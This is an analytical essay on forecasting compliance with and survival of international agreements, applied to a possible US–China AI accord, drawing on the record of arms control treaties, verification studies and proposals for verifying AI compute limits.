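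Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, compared water quality at border measuring stations on European rivers between 1990 and 2007, according to the kind of agreement the upstream and downstream countries had signed. The underlying problem was similar in every case because the upstream country always has less reason to clean up. Köppel and Sprinz also scored each agreement for precision (how deep and clear its obligations were) and delegation (whether it provided for monitoring and dispute settlement). Binding agreements did better than non-binding ones in every version of the analysis, and binding agreements with high precision and delegation did best.

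Köppel and Sprinz's study is careful but addresses a narrow question. As with the NPT, the governments most willing to sign may have been those already planning to act. Köppel and Sprinz also expect binding agreements to work partly through national courts and legislatures. That mechanism is much weaker for a security deal with China, because its courts don't restrain its leadership.

Earlier research conflicts. Work by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young found that compliance was at best marginally higher when rules were binding, and that non-binding agreements did better at solving the underlying problem. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* calls the comparative studies "equivocal" and puts more weight on precise obligations and effective procedures for dealing with non-compliance.

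The conflict may arise partly because studies of "binding" agreements often capture the effects of other features too. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legality from its depth, which he calls substance, and its structure, meaning how it monitors and responds to violations. These can vary independently. For example, Raustiala quotes the lawyer Dinah Shelton's suggestion that states may accept closer scrutiny in a non-binding text precisely because it is non-binding. A comparison that ignores depth and structure will wrongly attribute their effects to legal status.

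Together, the studies justify lowering a compliance forecast by only a few percentage points when an accord is non-binding. Non-binding form matters more for survival, because the accord is easier to leave. Trump left the Iran deal less than three years after it was concluded, and needed no vote in Congress. But non-binding agreements can last, as the export control regimes have.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

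Non-binding texts are the foundation of the relationship between the United States and China. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the two countries pledged to respect each other's sovereignty and settle disputes peacefully, and both still cite it. In a 1982 communiqué, the United States promised to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. In 1992 George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island, which Beijing regarded as a clear violation of that promise.

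The table covers the best-known later agreements outside AI. The last column gives the first interruption, missed target or public accusation of breach, and how long after the agreement it occurred.

| Agreement | Promise | Measured outcome | First lapse or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military maritime talks, January 1998 | Meet regularly about safety at sea and in the air | Still meeting in November 2025, after a gap from late 2021 to April 2024 | China suspended military contacts, May 1999 (1.3 years) |
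| Defence hotline, February 2008 | Direct calls between defence chiefs | Used in calm periods; China refused a call in February 2023 | US official complained of unanswered hotlines, May 2021 (13 years) |
| Climate announcement, November 2014 | US emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025; Chinese CO₂ to peak around 2030 | US emissions about 20% below 2005 in 2024 | Trump announced exit from the Paris Agreement, June 2017 (2.6 years) |
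| Rules for air and sea encounters, November 2014 | Keep a safe distance and communicate | Over 180 risky Chinese interceptions in two years to autumn 2023, by the Pentagon's count | Pentagon called an interception unsafe, May 2016 (1.5 years) |
| Cyber pledge, September 2015 | No state theft of business secrets for commercial advantage | Intrusions fell by about 90%, mostly before the pledge | US trade office found that theft continued, March 2018 (2.5 years) |
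| Phase One trade deal, January 2020 | China to buy $200 billion more over two years than at 2017 levels | 57% of the total target; none of the extra $200 billion | First annual target missed, December 2020 (1 year) |
| Glasgow climate declaration, November 2021 | Joint working group; Chinese plan on methane | Methane plan published two years later, without a numerical target | China suspended climate talks, August 2022 (0.7 years) |
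| Geneva tariff truce, May 2025 | Cut tariffs by 115 percentage points each for 90 days | Cuts held; both sides extended the truce in August | Trump said China had "totally violated" it, 30 May 2025 (18 days) |
| Busan tariff truce, October 2025 | Suspend new tariffs and export controls for a year; China to buy US soybeans | US officials said in January 2026 that China had bought the first 12 million tonnes | Not scored |

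Phase One had the most legal apparatus of these agreements and one of the worst records. It had chapters, a date of entry into force and a procedure that let either side impose tariffs in response to a breach. Its targets were in dollars, so anyone could check them against trade statistics. The economist Chad Bown did so and found that China's purchases hadn't even returned to their 2017 level. The pandemic depressed trade in 2020, and the target of $200 billion in extra purchases was probably unrealistic from the start. The United States never used the tariff procedure to punish the shortfall.

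The tariff truces had much less legal structure but held up better. Within weeks of Geneva, the United States accused China of delaying exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and China objected to new American restrictions on chips. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later they agreed on another truce at Busan. They probably kept negotiating more because each could seriously harm the other within weeks than because of anything in the agreements' terms.

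The military agreements have lasted longest but have been least reliable in a crisis. China suspended military contacts in 1999 after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade, and cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary immediately asked for a call, but his Chinese counterpart declined. American officials tend to see hotlines as protection against accidents. Many Chinese officials seem to see contact as a reward for the other side's good behaviour, and worry that making encounters safer would encourage more American surveillance near their coast.

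The 180 interceptions show that dangerous flying continued under the 2014 rules, but here too we lack the total number of encounters, so we can't tell what share was dangerous. The Pentagon also chose which encounters to call risky. American officials reported a sharp drop in risky encounters after Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. The rules hadn't changed, so the state of the relationship probably mattered more than their wording.

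### The 2015 cyber pledge

In September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge didn't cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft of American officials' personnel files that Chinese hackers had recently carried out. The later intrusions into American telephone networks wouldn't have broken it either, unless the hackers passed business secrets to Chinese firms.

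No joint text is public. The White House announced the pledge in a fact sheet, and Beijing announced it in its own account of Xi's visit. Bradley and colleagues think the underlying agreement, still undisclosed in 2023, was probably a formal non-binding one.

The pledge at first seemed to work, but the decline in hacking had begun in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported on 262 intrusions since 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected were based in China, and found that the number had fallen by about 90% in two years. American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients.

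The pledge's estimated effect depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that intrusions fell from 60 a month to 20 in the 14 months before the pledge, then to 6 in the nine months after it. Crediting the pledge with the whole decline implies a reduction of 54 intrusions a month, while counting only from the signature implies 14. If the earlier trend had continued without the pledge, intrusions would have fallen to 20 × (1/3)^(9/14), or about 10, so the pledge would account for a reduction of only about 4.

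The last method may be too harsh. FireEye saw the steepest drop in the summer of 2015, when Washington was preparing sanctions and the two governments were negotiating. If Beijing cut back to get a deal before Xi's visit, the agreement caused part of the decline that came before the signature, as Poirier suggested for treaties in general. But the threat of sanctions could equally have caused it, and sanctions might have achieved the same without any pledge.

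FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected. It said the remaining groups were becoming more focused and calculated, and better concealment may explain some of the decline. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, the first a day after the announcement.

American officials gradually concluded that China had resumed stealing from company networks. In March 2018 the US trade representative, building a case for tariffs, found that the Chinese government was still conducting and supporting such theft. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he added that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking on behalf of China's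 security ministry, and the deputy attorney general said that the conduct violated the pledge. China denied the accusations.

The officials who made these charges served in an administration already in a trade war with China, so politics may have influenced the timing. But private security companies had also seen Chinese commercial hacking revive. Most plausibly, the pledge, or the pressure behind it, reduced theft for two or three years. A 2015 forecast of whether China would comply could have been right or wrong depending on the deadline and on whose finding settled the question.

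### A rate from seven cases

A three-year rate should use only agreements made before 2023, so that each has had three full years. Counting the Geneva truce because it ran into trouble quickly, while leaving out the Busan agreement because its three years aren't up, would make the record look worse than it is.

That leaves seven agreements. Five were still in use three years later: the maritime talks; the hotline; the rules for encounters; the cyber pledge, which neither government had renounced; and the Glasgow declaration, whose working group was meeting again by 2024. One of the two parties had dropped out of the 2014 climate announcement, and Phase One's purchase targets had expired. Laplace's rule gives (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 67%.

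Only the hotline went three years without an interruption, a missed target or a public charge of breach. By the same rule, the chance of that is (1 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 22%.

| Outcome after three years | Cases | Laplace estimate | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in use | 5 of 7 | 67% | 36% to 92% |
| No lapse or dispute | 1 of 7 | 22% | 3% to 51% |

A single judgment can change these estimates by 11 percentage points. Dating the cyber dispute from Joyce's remarks instead of the trade office's report puts it just past the three-year mark, which raises the 22% estimate to 33%. Treating Phase One as still in use, because neither side cancelled the rest of the text, raises the 67% estimate to 78%.

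The seven cases are also not all independent. China stopped the maritime talks and the climate talks on the same day in August 2022, for a reason unrelated to either. A US election ended the 2014 climate commitment. An AI accord would face the same risks, however well the parties drafted it.

The list also consists of famous agreements, and less prominent ones may hold up better. The US and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and have kept renewing it, most recently in December 2024, after letting it lapse for a few months. Including it would raise the survival estimate only from 67% to 70%, but there may be many similar agreements.

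For a bilateral AI channel, reasonable starting estimates are a 67% chance that the two governments will still be using it after three years and a 22% chance that it will have run without a suspension or public quarrel. It is harder to estimate whether Beijing would answer a call after a serious AI incident, because there is no usable count of all the calls made, and refused calls make the news more often than answered ones. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart in January 2021, two days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, but that crisis was not a dispute with China. After the confrontations of 2001, 2022 and 2023, Chinese officials delayed or refused contact. The estimated chance that they would answer within a day of an AI incident should start well below 67%.

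## How does missing verification change compliance rates?

Verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, affects both how often governments cheat and how much of that cheating is recorded. When a government refuses a hotline call, the other side knows at once. But a government that secretly trained an AI system forbidden by an accord might go undetected for years, and a forecaster who counted known violations would score it as compliant.

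The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have nearly the same members, which allows a rough comparison. The BWC, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001. The CWC, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and relevant facilities, including commercial chemical plants, and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

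### Two bans, one with inspectors

The US State Department regularly publishes its view of which governments are breaking arms control agreements. It judged that Russia and North Korea were violating the BWC in 2024, and had concerns about China and Iran (State Department, 2025). *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists the four governments that the department accused of failing to uphold their CWC commitments in 2021.

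| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 186 | 193 |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Violators, according to the US | Russia, North Korea | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Syria |
| Share of parties | 1.1% | 2.1% |

By this count, the treaty with inspectors has twice as many violators. Inspections probably didn't encourage cheating, though, and the way each case was discovered suggests a different explanation.

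The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1975 and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while a member. The United States formally accused it in 1984, defectors later supplied the details, and President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme in April 1992, 17 years after the treaty entered into force. Iraq, which ratified the BWC in 1991, hid most of its biological programme even from the UN inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the programme came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. For North Korea, there is only the American assessment. The North Korean government sent the other members one report in 1990, declaring that it had nothing relevant to disclose, and has sent none since.

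Those reports are the BWC's only routine source of information. Sending them is a political commitment, and a little over 110 of the 186 parties did so in 2024. Russia sends them regularly but always writes "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

The best-known violations of the CWC came to light because people were poisoned. Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stockpile, and went on to use sarin and chlorine in its civil war. OPCW inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. In March 2018, a former Russian spy and his daughter collapsed in Salisbury, England, from a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. The cases of Iran and Myanmar are less clear, since US complaints against them mostly concern undeclared activities from decades ago.

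Routine inspection did not provide the first evidence in any of these cases. The chemical violations were easier to find because governments used the weapons, while a laboratory that only stores anthrax leaves no victims. Death counts don't measure violations, however. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reports that chemical weapons have killed thousands since 1993, but Syria's deadliest attack, in August 2013, came weeks before it joined the treaty.

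Inspections did more to clear governments that had complied. One example is China, which by American accounts once had both chemical and biological weapons. It declared a small, dismantled chemical programme in 1997. Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that over 500 OPCW inspections have since verified the dismantling, and that American allegations have become milder. By contrast, the State Department still can't tell whether China ever eliminated the biological programme it is thought to have run until at least the late 1980s. China may have kept both promises, but there is evidence only that it kept the chemical one.

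A forecaster can't estimate the size of inspections' effect from these two treaties. Chemical and biological weapons differ in military value and in how easily a government can hide them, and both columns of the table rest on the judgments of the US government, whose list of countries changes over time. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2005 the State Department named six countries, including Cuba and Syria, as possessing or pursuing biological arms. Neither Cuba nor Syria is among the countries the department assessed under the BWC in 2025.

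### Correcting for violations that nobody finds

The measurement problem fits in one line:

recorded violations = true violations × detection probability

Detection probability is the chance that a violation, if it happens, becomes known. Dividing the number of known violators by this probability gives an estimate of the true number. For example, if a hypothetical agreement has 20 parties, four known violators, and a detection probability of 40%, the estimate is 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 violators. Estimated compliance is therefore 50%, compared with 80% on record.

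The correction is sensitive to the detection probability, which nobody observes directly. At 80% detection, the four known violators imply five in all. At 20%, they imply 20, which is every party, and a lower probability would imply more violators than parties. Even if detection is exactly 40%, the true total is uncertain because chance affects how many violators are caught. If every total from 4 to 20 was equally likely beforehand, finding four would be consistent with anything from about 5 to 19 true violators.

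Inspections deter some violations and expose more of the rest, so the same formula can explain why Washington has found four violators of the chemical convention, which has inspectors, and only two of the biological one, which doesn't. If Washington notices 80% of chemical violators but only 20% of biological ones (both figures are invented), those findings imply five chemical violators and ten biological ones. The chemical convention then has the better record, with 2.6% of its parties in violation compared with 5.4% for the biological convention.

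Detection also takes time. If each violator has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, about 10% will be discovered within two years and 40% within ten (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Most forecasting questions about AI accords close within a few years, so they will resolve before much of the cheating is discovered.

The formula assumes that every accusation is true. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised that year's American findings for offering little evidence. In the most serious error, American intelligence concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, but Coe and Vaynman cite the later official finding that it had suspended the programmes by 1996. To allow for such errors, suppose that accusers name 40% of violators and wrongly name 10% of the parties that comply. If *V* is the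 number of true violators, the four accusations among 20 parties equal 0.4*V* + 0.1(20 − *V*), which gives a *V* of about 7 instead of 10.

Some accusations stay unresolved even with good monitoring. In February 2026 an American official said China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled it to fool seismic sensors. According to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026), the test-ban organization that runs the global sensor network found no such event at the time or in later analyses. Either the network missed a test or the American claim was wrong, so a forecaster needs to decide in advance whether to rely on official accusations or monitoring data when judging compliance.

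### Weak and strong nuclear inspections

Nuclear agreements are a better comparison because governments strengthened the inspections while the promise stayed the same. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) found that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of agreement had no known major failures, while weaker earlier systems did.

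Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's older system, inspectors checked the sites that a government declared. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from an inspected site. Governments that wanted a bomb worked at other sites. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were treaty members barred from having them. The older inspections missed the secret work of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. Inspectors caught only North Korea early, when they found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

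Inspectors detected one of the seven programmes, a rate of 14%, or 22% by Laplace's rule. This is one of the few real figures available for a detection probability, but it counts only what inspectors found, and other people often found the rest. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, after which inspectors confirmed violations. The true rate could be lower still, because the seven include only programmes that somebody eventually uncovered.

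After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments created the Additional Protocol, an add-on agreement that gives inspectors much easier access to undeclared sites. Iran is the one state Baker knows of that pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear activity there. One detection in one case is thin evidence (by Laplace's rule, the chance of detecting the next one is 67%). Even with the protocol, inspectors were still evaluating for 2021 whether 60 of the 132 states under it had undeclared material or activities.

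The American and Russian treaties with extensive inspections produced a single allegation of serious secret cheating, over the Russian missile that led the United States to leave the INF Treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but the case is weak evidence about inspections, because they ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, 13 years before the United States made the accusation. The monitoring relied mostly on satellites and other intelligence. The test-ban network's detection of six North Korean explosions is also weak evidence about verification, because North Korea announced them instead of trying to hide them.

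"No known major failures" therefore means that the strong systems have passed a few tests. Baker gives some reasons to think few failures have gone undiscovered. A government that has built a bomb usually wants its rivals to know, and new leaders often reveal their predecessors' secrets. The first reason doesn't apply well to AI, because a government could benefit from a secretly trained model, for example by using it for hacking, without revealing it.

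### Why governments accept so little inspection

Governments often do without strong inspection, which is puzzling if it works. Coe and Vaynman argue that a government refuses inspection because the inspectors would learn too much. The usual explanation is that rivals fear secret cheating, but they point out that a government could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that watches it. The first state keeps its promise if cheating would cost it at least as much as it would gain. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

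[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves compared with no deal, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, since the watching state will learn of the effort if it succeeds or if monitoring catches it first.

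With invented values of 10 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 1 for *k*, a detection probability of 11% is enough to keep the state from cheating if *λ* is 10%. The required probability rises to 38% if *λ* is 20% and to 71% if it is 30%, so monitoring has to be better when cheating brings its gains sooner.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always agree on enough of them to meet it. But an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of transparency, the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting what it had learned than from keeping the deal, so the inspected state won't allow that much. If this maximum is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

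Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam, so it never proved that it had disarmed. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to check on Germany, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its own military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which their spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements between Washington and Moscow covered weapons that each side could monitor alone. Together these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

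Coe and Vaynman chose the three cases themselves. A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can also cite spying as an excuse. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block an agreement only because the proposed inspections are too weak to satisfy them, which is plausible but hard to test.

The theory matters to a forecaster mainly because it implies that inspections are not randomly assigned. Governments have agreed to limits without inspections when they could monitor each other from outside, as with the first American and Soviet missile caps, or when there was little to check. The 2002 SORT treaty had no verification of its own. American intelligence could not have confirmed Russian compliance by itself, but expected Russia to comply because it could not afford a larger arsenal.

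Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement*, which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, describes the opposite selection effect for agreements with strong monitoring. She argues that rivals who expect each other to cheat usually sign nothing. When political upheaval in one of them makes that expectation less certain, they may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. Partners who trust each other rely on reports. A simple comparison of compliance rates would therefore make inspections look less useful than they are, just as intensive care would look harmful if its patients were compared with patients at home.

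An AI accord without inspections would be harder to verify than the first missile caps were, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't see what a computer is calculating. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast between warships and cyber weapons.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Two reports set out what governments could verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews methods for three sample goals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. The second is a July 2025 working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and engineers may have closed some of the gaps in verification since then.

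Large-scale AI development uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Inspectors could start counting these chips immediately if governments let them into data centres, and could install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Chips could also report their location by timing signals to servers around the world, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

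It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. One method is to account for chip-hours. The operator of a data centre lists the work done there, inspectors re-run a sample to check the list, and the unexplained hours must be too few for a banned training run. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 chips run for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm 95% of that. The remaining 1.1 million hours are too few for a run that needs 5 million. But five such data centres would together have 5.4 million unexplained hours, enough for that run, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

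The re-running needs a computing centre that both governments trust not to leak their models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They think it is more promising to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but not efficiently as part of a large training run. Inspectors would have to be on site but wouldn't need access to the code.

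| What a government might want to verify | Main method | State of the method in the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre holds the declared chips | Inspectors and cameras | Usable now, given access |
| No chips are hidden elsewhere | Tracking chips from the factory | Possible, but smuggled and older chips are a problem |
| Known chips are not doing a large banned training run | Re-running samples, slower connections, monitoring devices | Mostly needs development |
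| The tested model is the one in use | Secure hardware in the chip | Early versions, probably weak against a determined state |
| Nobody is breaking the rules on a small number of chips | None proposed | Outside the scope of Baker and colleagues |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around these three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Governments could use those with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

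If each of the three human layers (whistleblowing, interviews and spying) had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, at least one would succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7^3). But a government that picks loyal staff for a secret project defeats both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes spying harder too. If the layers always failed together, the combined chance would be 30%, the same as for one layer.

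Even perfect verification would show only whether parties followed the rule as written. Baker and colleagues stress that inspectors might confirm that a model used less than a set amount of computing without anyone knowing whether the limit made the model safe. A higher compliance rate wouldn't show that the rule had its intended effect.

### How far to adjust a forecast

Whether missing verification should raise or lower a compliance forecast depends on whether the question will be settled by true or recorded compliance. Suppose that well-inspected agreements have a recorded violation rate of 20% over five years and that 80% of violations are detected, so the true rate is 25%. Without inspections, detection might fall to 40%, and the true violation rate might rise to 40% because there is less to deter violations. The recorded rate would then be 16%. True compliance would fall from 75% to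 60%, while recorded compliance would rise from 80% to 84%.

These numbers are invented, and the historical record supports their direction better than their size. For questions about whether a violation will become publicly known, they suggest leaving the base rate alone or raising it by a few points. For questions about whether the parties will actually comply, a cut of 10 to 20 points seems reasonable if the accord restricts something at least one party badly wants to do. The older nuclear inspections found only one in seven secret programmes, so the larger cut is easier to defend. If a declaration requires nothing new, the cut should be close to zero.

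If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals seldom sign deep limits that they can't check, so a lack of verification mainly lowers the chance of signing. Unverified accords are therefore more likely to ask little of their parties, and a US–China cap on training signed without inspections or another way to check it probably would.

Missing verification calls for a much smaller adjustment to survival rates than to compliance rates. No state has left the BWC in more than 50 years. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no verification provisions and is still operating. New START inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed, but the treaty still ran to its scheduled end almost six years later. Better detection can even shorten an agreement's life, since the United States might have stayed in the INF Treaty if it had never detected the Russian missile that violated it.

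Missing verification is therefore no reason to change the survival estimate for summit declarations and incident channels. A two-party cap is more vulnerable, because one government's suspicion is enough to end it and the other government cannot prove that it complied. Lowering the three-year estimate by about five percentage points would account for this, with a larger reduction over ten years because accusations accumulate.

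## How do dual use and commercial stakes change the odds?

Governments find inspections hardest to accept when a technology is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. But nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and governments have still agreed to limit many weapons, including long-range missiles, which share their basic design with satellite launchers. A forecaster therefore learns little from knowing only that a technology is dual use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) split dual use into two properties and checked how each relates to the agreements governments have reached.

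### Telling uses apart, and how far a technology has spread

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether companies develop and make them in the same way, where they operate, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the versions look alike, governments need more monitoring to catch cheating.

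Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's other forces. An inspector at a drone factory might learn how to defeat drones that the agreement doesn't cover, or how to copy a profitable commercial model. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, low distinguishability means a deal needs more transparency, while high integration means a government will allow less.

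Both properties can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries then agreed to the first missile caps.

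Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons after the 1960s. When governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for. In the 1970s, both countries developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it, and could therefore also destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

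Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods when their properties changed, which gives 29 episodes:

| Military use easy to tell apart? | Spread of the technology | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Niche | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Yes | Widespread | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| No | Niche | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
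| No | Widespread | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the "dead zone". Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

The pattern mostly reflects how easily military and civilian uses could be told apart. Governments reached an agreement in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to distinguish, and in 4 of the 11 where they weren't. The evidence that integration, or how widespread the technology is, also matters is much weaker. It rests on those 11 episodes, where governments reached agreements in 3 of 6 at one level of integration and 1 of 5 at the other. Integration seems to have more effect on the form of agreements. For widespread technologies, governments mostly relied on their own intelligence or put tight limits on inspections.

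The 18 out of 18 is less impressive than it looks, because three of those agreements were terms that the winners of a war imposed on the losers. A single treaty can also fill several rows, as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did for aircraft and armoured vehicles.

The bottom two rows depend on a debatable classification. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons the same scores on both properties, but call the chemical ones niche and put the biological ones in the dead zone. Moving biological weapons to the niche row would leave the dead zone with no agreements in four episodes. Moving chemical weapons to the dead zone instead would give it two agreements in six episodes, and one of those agreements, the CWC, has routine inspections.

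By Laplace's rule, one agreement in five episodes implies a 29% chance of an agreement on the next such technology, but that chance is spread over decades. The five dead-zone episodes cover about 317 years in total, or 182 excluding motor vehicles, which nobody seems to have tried to limit. One agreement in that time implies a 1.6% to 2.7% chance in any five-year period. I would treat that as a lower bound, because governments are paying far more attention to AI than they paid to most of these technologies in a typical year.

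### Where does AI belong?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. An AI system's purpose is hidden in its code, so telling whether it is military or civilian would require access to its inner workings. AI is also likely to spread through both armies and economies, so governments would fear what that access would reveal. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on coordination failures, ranks AI as a harder case than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on all eight dimensions it considers, and calls a ban on military AI that permits civilian AI "structurally impossible".

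That argument is strong against a ban on military AI, but much weaker against a rule that applies regardless of use. The nuclear test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those for mining or digging canals, so inspectors don't have to determine what an explosion was for. Similarly, a limit on the largest training runs would require inspectors to judge size instead of purpose. Baker and colleagues confine their verification proposals to large-scale computing partly so that governments can leave smaller projects alone. They also want checks that show whether a model obeys the rules without revealing the model, which would ease the fear of espionage if engineers can make them work.

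Vaynman and Volpe's data may also be less relevant to AI than their forecast suggests. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much military AI fits that description. They note that governments have signed no agreements limiting the excluded technologies, but think this is partly because governments had little to gain from mutual restraint. If governments come to fear advanced AI in its own right, neither the included nor the excluded technologies are a close match.

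Another option is to regulate behaviour. A government can see that someone has attacked a power grid without knowing what software the attacker owns. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this route for technologies in the dead zone, although other governments can then respond only after the damage is done.

A forecaster should therefore place each proposed accord in the table, not AI as a whole. A ban on military uses of AI belongs in the dead zone. A cap on the largest training runs is closer to chemical weapons, where the industry is large and outsiders can't easily tell what its work is for, but the sites that matter are few enough to list. Because the cap would restrict both civilian and military projects, no one would need to tell them apart, but companies would bear much more of the cost.

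### Trade secrets and the 2001 protocol

In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added on-site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators had worked on the 218-page text for six and a half years. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) describes how the talks fell apart after the American speech.

The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the American reasons. Donald Mahley, who led the US delegation, argued that visits could expose trade secrets even if inspectors followed the rules. A plant's total capacity reveals its market size and likely profits, and its equipment layout may be what makes it efficient. A company that used the draft's safeguards to hide this information might look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion. Other delegations were less worried,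 and Mahley quoted one that wanted the references to business secrets deleted because they concerned only a few advanced countries.

Trade secrets were only part of Mahley's case against the protocol. He also feared for American research on defences against biological weapons, and he claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. If he believed that, the United States would probably have rejected the protocol without any commercial objection. Critics disputed whether the draft created several of the risks he described. The episode shows that commercial secrecy can count against signing, but a forecaster can't infer from it how much.

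Mahley's explanation of why the approach to chemical weapons wouldn't work for biological weapons is useful for AI. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so governments can list every plant and treat an unlisted one as suspicious. For biology, he estimated that the United States had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and the list changes often. Training the largest AI models currently looks more like chemistry, but adapting an existing model for harm looks more like biology because it may take only a few chips.

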